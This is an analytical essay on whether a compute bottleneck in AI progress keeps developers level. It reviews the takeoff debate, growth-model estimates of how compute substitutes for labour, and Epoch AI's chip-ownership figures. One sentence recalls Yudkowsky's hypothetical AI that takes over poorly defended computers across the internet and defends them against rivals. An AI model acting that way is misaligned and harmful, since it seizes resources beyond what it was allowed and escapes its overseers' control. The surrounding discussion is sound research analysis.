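# Unequal compute and the lead it gives when AI progress is limited by compute

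## What a compute limit is, and why some expect it to keep developers level

In artificial intelligence (AI), compute means the specialised chips that developers use to build and run their models, and the running time on those chips. Developers also need researchers and data, but some expect compute to become the input that limits progress. People sometimes conclude that if nobody can progress faster than their chips allow, no company or state can get far ahead of the rest. Whether they are right matters a good deal, because the checks that states and companies exert on one another work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But the conclusion holds only if competitors have similar amounts of compute or can get it quickly, and a shortage of compute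 does not ensure either.

### Uses and measures

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model. Research compute goes into experiments to find better methods, such as small-scale trials of new designs. Inference compute runs finished models, either for customers or as automated researchers inside the company. All three draw on the same stock of chips, and outsiders know little about how developers divide it. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they split research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research work.

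The last of these could become very large. The same paper estimates that if AI systems reach expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Chips would then provide the research labour as well as run the experiments.

Because chips differ in power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A company with 10,000 H100s and 4,000 newer chips that each do two and a half times the work of an H100 has 20,000 H100e. The conversion is rough, since a chip's advantage varies with the task and with its memory and network connections. H100e measures capacity, as kilowatts do for a power station, so the amount of compute a project uses also depends on time. A training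 run that occupies 10,000 H100e for 90 days uses 900,000 H100e-days.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer with 10,000 H100e and algorithms three times as efficient as a rival's has as much effective compute as the rival has with 30,000 H100e. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis of how AI might speed up its own development, put the recent doubling time of effective training compute at about three months.

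### Compute-bound progress

Progress is compute-bound when extra research labour cannot speed it up much unless compute grows too. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the usual argument for expecting this, then disputes it. The argument is that machine learning is empirical, so researchers have to run experiments to learn what works. Planning the experiments better helps only up to a point, after which additional researchers wait for the same machines. Good ideas also get harder to find, so each one takes more experiments than the last, and with a fixed stock of chips progress eventually slows.

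An economist's version of the same thought uses a standard production formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour, and α is a weight between the two inputs. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the scarcer input limits progress, so the pace cannot rise above α^(1/ρ) × K however much labour a developer adds. Forethought gives an example with α at one half and compute fixed at 1. If ρ is −0.2, unlimited labour makes progress about 32 times as fast as at the start. If ρ is −0.4, the limit is about six times. Nobody has settled which value suits AI research, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on a compute bottleneck mixed.

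If compute does not limit progress, AI could improve rapidly on fixed hardware. AI systems would improve algorithms and training data, and the better software would produce AI systems that could improve it further, all on chips the developer already has. In Forethought's account of this loop, the main delay is the time to train a new leading model, roughly three months. Improvement through better chips takes longer, because manufacturers must fit the new technology into their factories and then produce the chips in quantity, and improvement through more factories takes years. If the software loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself, power would concentrate with whoever owns the chips and the algorithms. A compute limit therefore looks reassuring, since it would remove the fastest way for one developer to get far ahead of the others.

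### The parity argument

The step from a compute limit to rough equality, the parity argument, runs as follows.

1. Past some point, a developer cannot speed up its progress much without more compute.
2. Compute is physical. Somebody has to make the chips, house them and power them, so no developer can multiply its stock overnight.
3. Chip makers and cloud companies sell compute in a market, so what one developer can buy, its rivals can buy too.
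4. Therefore no developer can suddenly outrun the rest, and rivals stay roughly level.

The numbered version is a reconstruction from parts of a long debate over AI "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to systems far beyond it. The best-known defenders of a gradual takeoff claim less than this version does and give different reasons.

In *Takeoff speeds*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) thought AI progress was more likely to accelerate continuously across many groups than through a breakthrough within a small one. He expected world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. His main reason was that somebody would work out how to build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) before anybody built the real thing, and that this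 version would already transform the world. Investors would fund it because, if a project could one day raise a certain sum to train a system able to take over the world, somebody could almost certainly have profited by raising half that sum six months earlier to train one that could transform it.

All of this compares AI systems at successive dates, not firms at the same date, and it relies on continuity and investment, whereas the parity argument relies on scarce chips. Christiano associates a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, with the fast case. The gradual case does not rule one out, because a system at half the price helps a rival only if the rival can raise half the money.

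A continuous takeoff can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden jumps. The essay reviews a compute-centred model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. A developer one year behind would trail by about a third of that transition.

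Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, comes closer to making a claim about rival developers. In late 2008 he debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a single AI to improve itself fast enough to leave everything else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Near its end, Hanson asks the reader to imagine a large community of developers who mostly follow common standards and share "content", his word for a system's many small, modular parts. If AI systems improve mainly by accumulating such content, he writes, the whole sector might grow very quickly, but it is hard to imagine "one AI project zooming vastly ahead of others".

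That claim depends on how much knowledge developers share. Hanson says that information leaks and common sources would limit inequality between developers, and he explains the milder inequality of the farming and industrial revolutions in the same way. Compute plays only a small part in his case. When Yudkowsky objected that economic models leave out an AI's ability to expand its own hardware and redesign its own software, Hanson answered that his models already include both among the parts of a mind that agents can buy and sell. This answer is close to premise 3, but it doesn't address how much compute each developer can afford.

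Yudkowsky also describes a compute limit in the exchange, but it supports the opposite conclusion. In his scenario, an AI that becomes able to improve itself rises rapidly to near the limits of its current hardware, so an AI with more chips would presumably reach a higher level of capability.

### The missing premise

The conclusion about how far apart developers are doesn't follow from premises 1 and 2, which cover only how fast a developer can move. Compute can limit every developer's speed without limiting them all equally. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that developers have similar amounts of compute or that those with less can get more before the gap matters.

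With α still at one half and ρ at −0.2 in the production formula, a developer with three times the compute of another progresses only about 1.7 times as fast while both have the same ordinary research staff (L = 1). If both then add automated researchers without limit, the smaller developer's speed approaches its ceiling of 32 and the larger one's approaches 96, so the ratio of their speeds rises to three. Unequal compute therefore matters more when compute limits progress more tightly, which is nearly the reverse of what the parity argument suggests. If the automated researchers run on the developers' chips, the developer with more compute also has more of them. The calculation covers only the pace at one moment and assumes that doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Whether a faster pace builds up into a growing lead depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

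Taken alone, the physical nature of compute (premise 2) supports the view that gaps between developers change slowly. Chips take months or years to install, so a leader can't quickly pull ahead and a follower can't quickly catch up. Developers that start level stay level for a while, but if one starts with three times as much compute, that gap persists too.

The argument therefore depends on the market, where developers can buy compute if they can pay the price, sellers have stock, and governments allow the sale. These conditions don't give every developer an equal share. Buying is also not the only way to acquire compute. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky raised the case of an AI that takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and then defends them against other AIs.

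Hanson had stated the missing premise, though not as part of an argument about compute. Early in the debate he listed factors that make the best competitor in an industry much better than the second best or the average. The first was variance in resources, since competitors' performance differs more when their resources differ more. The next was cumulative advantage, where earlier wins help a competitor win again, followed by the chance to seize a resource for much less than it is worth. He also listed forces that narrow the gap between competitors, such as information leaks and mutual dependence between firms. Yudkowsky replied that he agreed with every factor, so both accepted that unequal resources widen the gap, though they disagreed about almost everything else on the subject.

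Mutual dependence is the best reason to think that a need for new chips spreads power. When a leader needs inputs from other firms, some of its gains go to those suppliers. Forethought argues similarly that an acceleration requiring better chips as well as better software would probably involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands alongside the United States, and would distribute power across the semiconductor supply chain. That is a wider distribution than software progress alone would give. But a chip maker can have bargaining power over the leading developer without any second developer keeping pace, and it may well prefer to sell to whoever pays most.

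### Parity, a stable lead and an escape

A lead can be measured as a ratio of effective compute or as a lag in time, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. If effective compute doubles every three months for everyone, a developer with four times as much as its rival is six months ahead. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same fourfold ratio is a lead of only two months.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, an essay on whether a gradual takeoff can still end in a decisive strategic advantage, gives a reason to expect a leader's advantage in time to shrink even as its advantage in progress grows. Suppose the leading project produces 10 percent of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90 percent from public discoveries. The essay compares the rivals to two cars with a strong wind behind both. The front car moves slightly further ahead in distance, but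 its lead in time becomes much shorter. The example is about ideas, which can spread freely in a way that chips cannot, so it applies to compute only to the extent that outside supply adds chips to every developer's data centres at a similar rate.

Parity means that the main developers stay close in effective compute, or become close again soon after one pulls ahead. Similar holdings of compute would be evidence of parity, as would cases where a developer that had fallen behind bought or built enough capacity to catch up within months. Similarly capable models are weaker evidence, because good methods may be spreading quickly between developers with very unequal compute. In that case, the models could diverge if the methods stopped spreading.

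With a stable lead, one developer stays ahead by a roughly constant margin. Over several generations of models, compute shares (the fraction of the world's AI compute that each party owns or uses) would be unequal but steady, and rivals would reach each new level of capability after a roughly constant delay. A single generation is weak evidence of a stable lead because release dates depend on commercial decisions as well as ability.

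An escape is a lead that keeps widening until rivals can no longer catch up or counterbalance the leader. A gap that widened for a year would not be enough to establish one. Stronger evidence would be what Hanson calls cumulative advantage, where being ahead helps the leader get further ahead. The leader would use better models to earn revenue or automate research, then use those gains to acquire a rising share of the world's compute or develop methods that never leave the company, and its lead would grow in both ratio and time. Rivals would also have to be unable to respond. A developer that used 40 percent of the world's AI compute could be far ahead of every single competitor while the others together used 60 percent. Its lead would become an escape only if the others could not combine their compute, or add to it, in time to catch up or counterbalance the leader.

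## Growth models: what extra compute gains a developer

A developer with three times as many chips as its rival could end up with slightly better models, much better models or a lead that grows without limit. The outcome depends on how research turns compute into better algorithms, and on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Growth economists have standard tools for both questions, and several have recently applied them to AI.

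### The research equation

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a developer's progress with one equation:

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the developer's algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant θ measures the overall productivity of research. F(K, L) is research effort, which combines research compute K and research labour L through the production formula in the previous section. The elasticity of substitution, here written σ, again determines whether the scarcer input limits research effort.

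The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only about half. The exponent φ describes how existing methods affect the search for new ones. When φ equals 1, constant effort improves algorithms by a constant percentage each year. Each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last if φ is below 1, and less if it is above 1.

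Whitfill and Wu then suppose that somebody invents an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher and takes c units of compute to run. A developer with inference compute K_inf can run A × K_inf / c copies, because better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. Its research labour is its human staff plus those copies. Holding the stock of chips fixed, they ask when algorithms would improve explosively, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. The condition depends on σ:

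- If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only if φ > 1.
- If σ equals 1, growth is explosive if φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of compute in F.
- If σ is above 1, growth is explosive if φ + λ > 1.

In the first case, compute caps research effort, so extra copies eventually add nothing and only the A^φ term can keep the growth rate rising. In the third case, copies can substitute for experiments, so effort grows along with A. In the middle case, effort also grows with A, but more slowly. With φ at 0.5, λ at 0.6 and γ at 0.5, growth is explosive only if σ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 fairly implausible, because a human staff of constant size could then produce an explosion without AI. Whether a software explosion is possible and whether compute limits progress therefore both depend largely on σ.

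### Two estimates of substitution

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one firm in one year. They assumed that firms choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research they want to do. If compute becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to staff and a firm raises its compute per employee by more than 10 percent in response, σ is above 1 and compute is replacing labour. If the firm raises it by less than 10 percent, σ is below 1.

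The baseline estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour close substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. In this version, the input alongside labour is the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

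The factor x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If they can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth the size of a full training run, x is 1,000. This version gave an estimate of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

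The two estimates disagree because they measure the price of compute differently. Over the decade, the share of firms' research budgets spent on compute rose and the share spent on wages fell. The baseline version uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages, so firms were moving towards the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if compute could replace researchers. The second version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. In that version, firms spent more on an input whose price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

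The baseline has somewhat better data. In the other version's favour, adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate a great deal, which shouldn't happen if the baseline described research correctly.

The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every firm and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. That makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain its very close fit. A constant error in the one-third figure would matter little, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the result.

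The figure itself is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. The two sources' ratios are far apart, though they may define training differently.

The baseline estimate is also sensitive to the method and data used. A different method of calculating compute prices lowered it to 0.89, which implies complements rather than substitutes. With data from 2020 onwards it was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The second version's estimate stayed near or below zero in every check, though all the checks share its main weakness. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

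### Why compute may not bind soon

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's analysis of compute bottlenecks that even if σ is below 1, compute might not limit progress for a long time. The usual estimates of σ come from other parts of the economy, such as manufacturing. Applied to AI research, they imply that unlimited research labour could make progress only 2 to 100 times as fast as it is today.

Davidson gives several reasons to distrust these estimates. The studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. They measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. Long-run estimates also tend to show weaker bottlenecks than short-run ones, perhaps because firms gradually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Factories take years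 to do this, but fast automated researchers might do it in days or weeks.

He also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Both inputs then grow during a software explosion, whereas the original objection assumed that one of them stayed fixed.

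A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because the frontier moves too. Davidson answers that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller runs. He adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against the strict claim that only near-frontier experiments matter. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if research labour grew a thousandfold while compute stayed fixed, since nobody has observed that.

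Davidson's other main argument is that the ceilings are implausibly low. He thinks abundant researchers could speed up progress at least tenfold by running smaller trials, stopping weak experiments early and optimising every part of the software. He bases this on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could defend a low ceiling. He thinks σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, the exact value makes little difference until total research labour is about 100,000 times the human contribution. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

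Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out a software explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but they do not know whether that is the case. Researchers can already do some extrapolation from very small runs, though these may be of little use for predicting what works at much larger scales.

Davidson's argument is about the overall pace of progress, but compute affects the gap between two developers much sooner. In the previous section's example, where σ was 0.83, having three times as much compute made a developer 1.7 times as fast as its rival with ordinary staff and three times as fast with unlimited labour. Much of that rise comes long before either developer reaches its ceiling. The ratio is already 2.4 when both have multiplied their labour by 1,000, and 2.7 when they have multiplied it by 100,000.

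### What a lasting difference in compute does

Suppose now that compute does bind. Both developers have so much research labour that more would add almost nothing, so research effort is proportional to compute, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = B A^φ K^λ

where B is a constant. One developer always has r times the compute of the other, each uses only the methods it has discovered itself, and φ is below 1. Dividing by A^φ and adding up progress over time gives:

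A(t)^(1−φ) = A(0)^(1−φ) + (1 − φ) B ∫ K^λ dt

The last term is r^λ times as large for the richer developer at every date. As it grows, the starting value A(0) matters less and less. The ratio of the two developers' algorithmic efficiency therefore tends to:

r^(λ/(1−φ))

The result is the same whether the two developers' chip stocks stay fixed or grow, as long as one remains r times the other. The richer developer's lead levels off because being ahead means working on harder problems, and it lasts because the poorer developer reaches those problems with fewer chips. The lead depends on this difference in compute. If the two had equal compute, an early advantage in algorithms would fade.

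The lead depends on λ/(1 − φ), which economists call the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues report central estimates from Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r is 3, the richer developer's algorithms end up about 3.7 times as efficient with returns of 1.2, and about 8.1 times as efficient with returns of 1.9. Effective compute also includes the threefold advantage in chips, so the total advantage is about 11-fold in the first case and 24-fold in the second.

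A rough check gives similar returns. Cunningham and colleagues show that, in steady growth, the returns equal the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3 to 10 a year and the stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. If research effort grew as fast as the stock of chips, the returns would be about 0.9 to 1.9. All these figures describe whole fields in which developers read one another's papers, so they may not hold for a developer working alone.

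The lead takes time to reach its full size. If λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, returns are 1.2. With these values, if two developers start with the same algorithms, the one with more compute has algorithms 2.2 times as good by the time the other has improved its own fourfold. The ratio is 3.4 when the developer with less compute has improved its algorithms a hundredfold, and its limit is 3.7.

The result also relies on φ being below 1. If φ were exactly 1, each developer's algorithms would improve by a fixed percentage a year, and the percentage would be higher for the developer with more compute. Under a compute limit, the ratio between the two developers' algorithmic levels would then grow without bound, even if neither developer's share of the chips changed.

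### What counts as an experiment

In the near-frontier version of the equation, the research input is research compute divided by training compute. A developer with three times its rival's compute might use three times as much for experiments and for training each model. The increases cancel, so it runs the same number of near-frontier experiments as its rival. If those experiments are the bottleneck, both developers improve their algorithms at the same pace, and their algorithmic efficiency converges.

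The richer developer is still ahead because it trains each model with three times as much compute, but with equally good algorithms its lead in effective training compute is threefold rather than 11-fold. It could instead keep its training runs as small as its rival's for a while and run three times as many near-frontier experiments. With returns of 1.2, its algorithms would eventually become 3.7 times as efficient as its rival's. This would exceed the threefold gain from larger training runs, but only in the long run and only if returns are above 1.

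Davidson's point that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve changes the result in the other direction. If doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments, the research input is A × K rather than K, and the equation becomes dA/dt = B A^(φ+λ) K^λ. The lead now settles at a fixed ratio only if φ + λ is below 1. This condition fails whenever the returns to research effort are above 1, as they are in all of Chan and colleagues' central estimates. Progress would then accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, and would do so first for the developer with more chips.

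| What limits research | Long-run ratio of algorithmic efficiency | Ratio of effective training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute as such | 3.7 | 11 |
| Experiments that grow with the developer's own models | 1 | 3 |
| Experiments that become cheaper as algorithms improve | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

*One developer has three times the other's compute for both research and training. Methods stay private, λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5.*

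The developer with more compute leads in all three cases. Its smallest lead is threefold, equal to the difference in compute, and would stay the same if developers shared all their methods at once. The third case is not what most people mean by a compute limit, since software alone could keep progress accelerating until it reached some physical bound.

All three cases hold r fixed, so they omit the cumulative advantage that could turn a stable lead into an escape. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models part of this process, the use of chips to run automated researchers, but not the compute that experiments need.

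### From a ratio to a delay

In the earlier example of doubling times, the same ratio became a shorter delay when growth sped up. More generally, if every developer's compute grows by a factor of g each year, a rival with 1/r of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level after:

ln r / ln g years

Two useful values of r are 1.46 and 2.83, which come from estimates of how many chips the largest companies hold. A reasonable value for g is 4, which lies between the growth of the total chip stock, about 3.3 times a year, and the fivefold yearly growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022 used in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025). At that rate, an r of 1.46 gives a delay of about three months, and an r of 2.83 gives a delay of about nine.

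If developers also share algorithms that improve threefold each year, everyone's effective compute grows 12 times a year, and the delays shrink to about two and five months. If the shared algorithms improve tenfold a year, the top of the range Cunningham and colleagues cite, the delays shrink to roughly one and three months.

| Growth in effective compute | Delay if r is 1.46 | Delay if r is 2.83 |
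|---|---|---|
| 12 times a year (chips and shared algorithms) | 2 months | 5 months |
| 4 times a year (chips only) | 3 months | 9 months |
| 1.4 times a year (cheaper chips, constant spending) | 1.1 years | 3.1 years |

In steady growth, keeping methods private doesn't add a second delay to the one for chips. If the poorer developer's compute follows the same path as the leader's nine months later, its discoveries eventually do too. The exponents λ and φ change the gap between the two developers' algorithms and the speed of improvement in the same proportion, so they cancel out of the delay. Sharing methods shortens the delay because the poorer developer gets new algorithms as soon as the leader does and only has to catch up on chips.

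The last row of the table poses a problem for the parity argument. It assumes that spending on chips has stopped growing, so compute grows only at the yearly rate of improvement in hardware performance per dollar that Gundlach and colleagues assume. When compute grows more slowly, every developer progresses more slowly, and the same ratio of chips means a much longer delay. Leads are short at present partly because the supply of compute is growing quickly.

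### Whether diminishing returns close the gap

A poorer developer can eventually reach every level of capability and still remain behind. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect is that training a model to a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. In the paper's example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys better performance over time.

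In a model by Pilz and colleagues, performance depends on how much a developer invests and how efficiently that money turns into results. They imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual with very little money. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches a new capability first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual gets there, the large investor has moved on to more advanced capabilities, so it stays ahead even as capabilities spread.

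The basic model assumes constant budgets and equal access to efficiency improvements. Pilz and colleagues think both assumptions understate the leader's advantage. The largest investors have increased their spending faster than others, and they increasingly keep their algorithms secret. Some of them also design their own chips, which probably cost them less than outside customers pay. However, the leader's advantage is reduced if it sells access to its model or releases the parameters, because a poorer developer can then sometimes use that model without training one.

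Gundlach and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the gap. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending on compute grows about 3.6 times a year, with a developer that always has $1,000 to spend. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4 times a year and algorithms that improve 2.8 times a year. They measure performance by loss, which describes how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and use a standard scaling law:

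Loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective training compute. Extra compute can shrink the first term but not the second, so loss can never fall below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in C cuts the first term by about 30 percent, so each one lowers loss by less than the one before.

Both developers start level. The frontier developer then pulls ahead, and under their equation the gap peaks at about 0.2 units of loss after a little over three years. By year ten it has narrowed to about 0.09, even though the frontier developer is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the gap takes about ten years to peak. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that models with small budgets will approach the performance of the best ones.

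The mathematics of the two papers is compatible, but they differ on whether further gains in performance keep their value as models approach the limit. Like Gundlach and colleagues, Pilz and colleagues say that a leader's advantage shrinks if returns diminish quickly or performance reaches a ceiling. They still expect the leader to stay ahead, because they assume that better performance will remain worth having. Gundlach and colleagues assume that as the difference in loss between models shrinks, the difference in what the models can do generally shrinks too.

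When the ratio of compute between two developers is constant, the leader's advantage shrinks if measured in loss but not if measured in time. A developer with 2.83 times its rival's effective training compute always has about 15 percent less reducible loss. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year for both, the absolute gap in loss shrinks by about a third every year, but the rival remains five months behind.

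Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), who include all three "Meek Models" authors, accept in a follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, that the conclusion depends on the measure. They prove that on any measure with an upper bound, such as a test score out of 100, the gap between developers eventually vanishes, even if one developer's compute grows exponentially faster than the other's. On a measure without a bound, the gap vanishes only if performance rises extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

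Two models can converge on one measure while staying apart on another. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that fails on 1 percent of steps has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and a model that fails on 0.5 percent has the same chance at about 138 steps. If both models then make a tenth as many errors, the gap between their failure rates shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05 percentage points, but the better model can still complete tasks twice as long.

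METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, similarly measures capability by the length of task that a system can complete. Fogelson and colleagues treat task length as unbounded, so a leader's advantage on it can last, though it may be small. In their account, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. By the same scaling law, a developer with 2.83 times its rival's compute could manage tasks only about 17 percent longer at the same reliability. However, the law describes text prediction and may not hold for other kinds of training. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument covers reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the results of their own attempts and can go beyond imitating human text.

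They also make an exception for direct competition, where a small difference in ability can decide who wins. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a reward for being the best can always go to the developer with more compute, even if every model is approaching the same limit. For a fixed task, such as finding a particular kind of software flaw, the developer with less compute only needs a model that can do it. When the two developers' models compete, its model must also match the leader's, and a lag of a few months can be enough to lose.

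## Chip inventories: how compute is divided among companies

The delay calculations above assumed that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic and 2.83 times as much as SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until SpaceX bought it. Both ratios come from estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI relies on proxies such as electrical power and spending and, as it acknowledges in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), on some guesswork.

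### Estimating who owns the chips

Estimating who owns AI compute starts with the number of chips sold. Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI compute, but it reports revenue, not chip counts. Epoch AI estimates the counts by splitting the revenue between chip types and dividing each part by that chip's average price. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia doesn't consistently disclose the split, and a mistake there matters because a newer GB200 chip has about two and a half times the capacity of an H100.

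A company's share of Nvidia's revenue can be used to estimate how many of Nvidia's chips it owns. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half divides. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, or about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI compares such figures with each company's capital spending and adjusts those that look wrong. It raised Meta's 2025 share from the analysts' 11 percent to about 13 percent, because 11 percent would have meant that a shrinking part of Meta's capital budget went to Nvidia during an AI building boom. Hyperscalers also pay perhaps 5 to 10 percent less than smaller cloud companies, so they get 3 to 6 percent more chips per dollar than the average price implies.

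Much of this evidence is old. The analysts' estimates stop in January 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. Nvidia's statements only partly fill the gap, because the company keeps changing the group of customers it describes. In some quarters it gives the share bought by "large cloud service providers", which apparently excludes Meta, and in others the share bought by all hyperscalers. If the smaller group accounts for 50 percent, the five hyperscalers account for about 60 percent.

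Google and Amazon also design their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium. Through 2025 it was clear who owned these chips, but not how many there were. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36 percent, after experts' comments led it to assume that Google had moved to newer versions faster. Two months later it cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, because Amazon had disclosed some volumes. Several of the gaps between developers reported below are smaller than these revisions.

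The method works best for CoreWeave, a cloud company that does little except rent out AI chips. CoreWeave disclosed that it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. In 2025 it reported only power, which reached 850 megawatts by the end of the year. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling and estimated that it had about 781,000 H100e in operation. At typical rental prices, those chips would have earned about $4.9 billion during the year, and CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. The hyperscalers don't report AI separately from their other business, so outsiders can't check their totals as closely.

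### Ownership at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, including almost 4 million in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta owned about 2.3 million, and Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world total. CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100e, including chips awaiting installation, and dozens of smaller cloud companies probably owned much of the rest.

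The evidence that the five companies' share has risen is stronger than the evidence for its exact level. Another Epoch AI estimate puts their share at about two thirds, up from about 60 percent. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted some of Oracle's chips twice and inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 percent. That correction alone would raise a share of two thirds to 70 percent.

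The published shares stop there because Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026, whose figures were not yet final. Evidence about later quarters is partial. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. In earlier years all of these would have counted as Google's. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, confirming that some now go to Anthropic, so Google's total can no longer be inferred from TPU shipments alone.

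All of these figures count chips sold by their makers, including those still in storage or waiting for installation. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

### Why owners and users differ

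A developer uses compute when its research, training or inference runs on chips, whether or not it owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. In 2025, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google.

Google and Meta own far more compute than their AI laboratories use. Google rents chips to outside customers and uses others for search, advertising and other products. Meta runs large recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, on the same kinds of chips as language models. Google's quarter of the world's compute is therefore a poor guide to how much its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses. OpenAI may have used more than Google DeepMind did, although it owned almost no chips.

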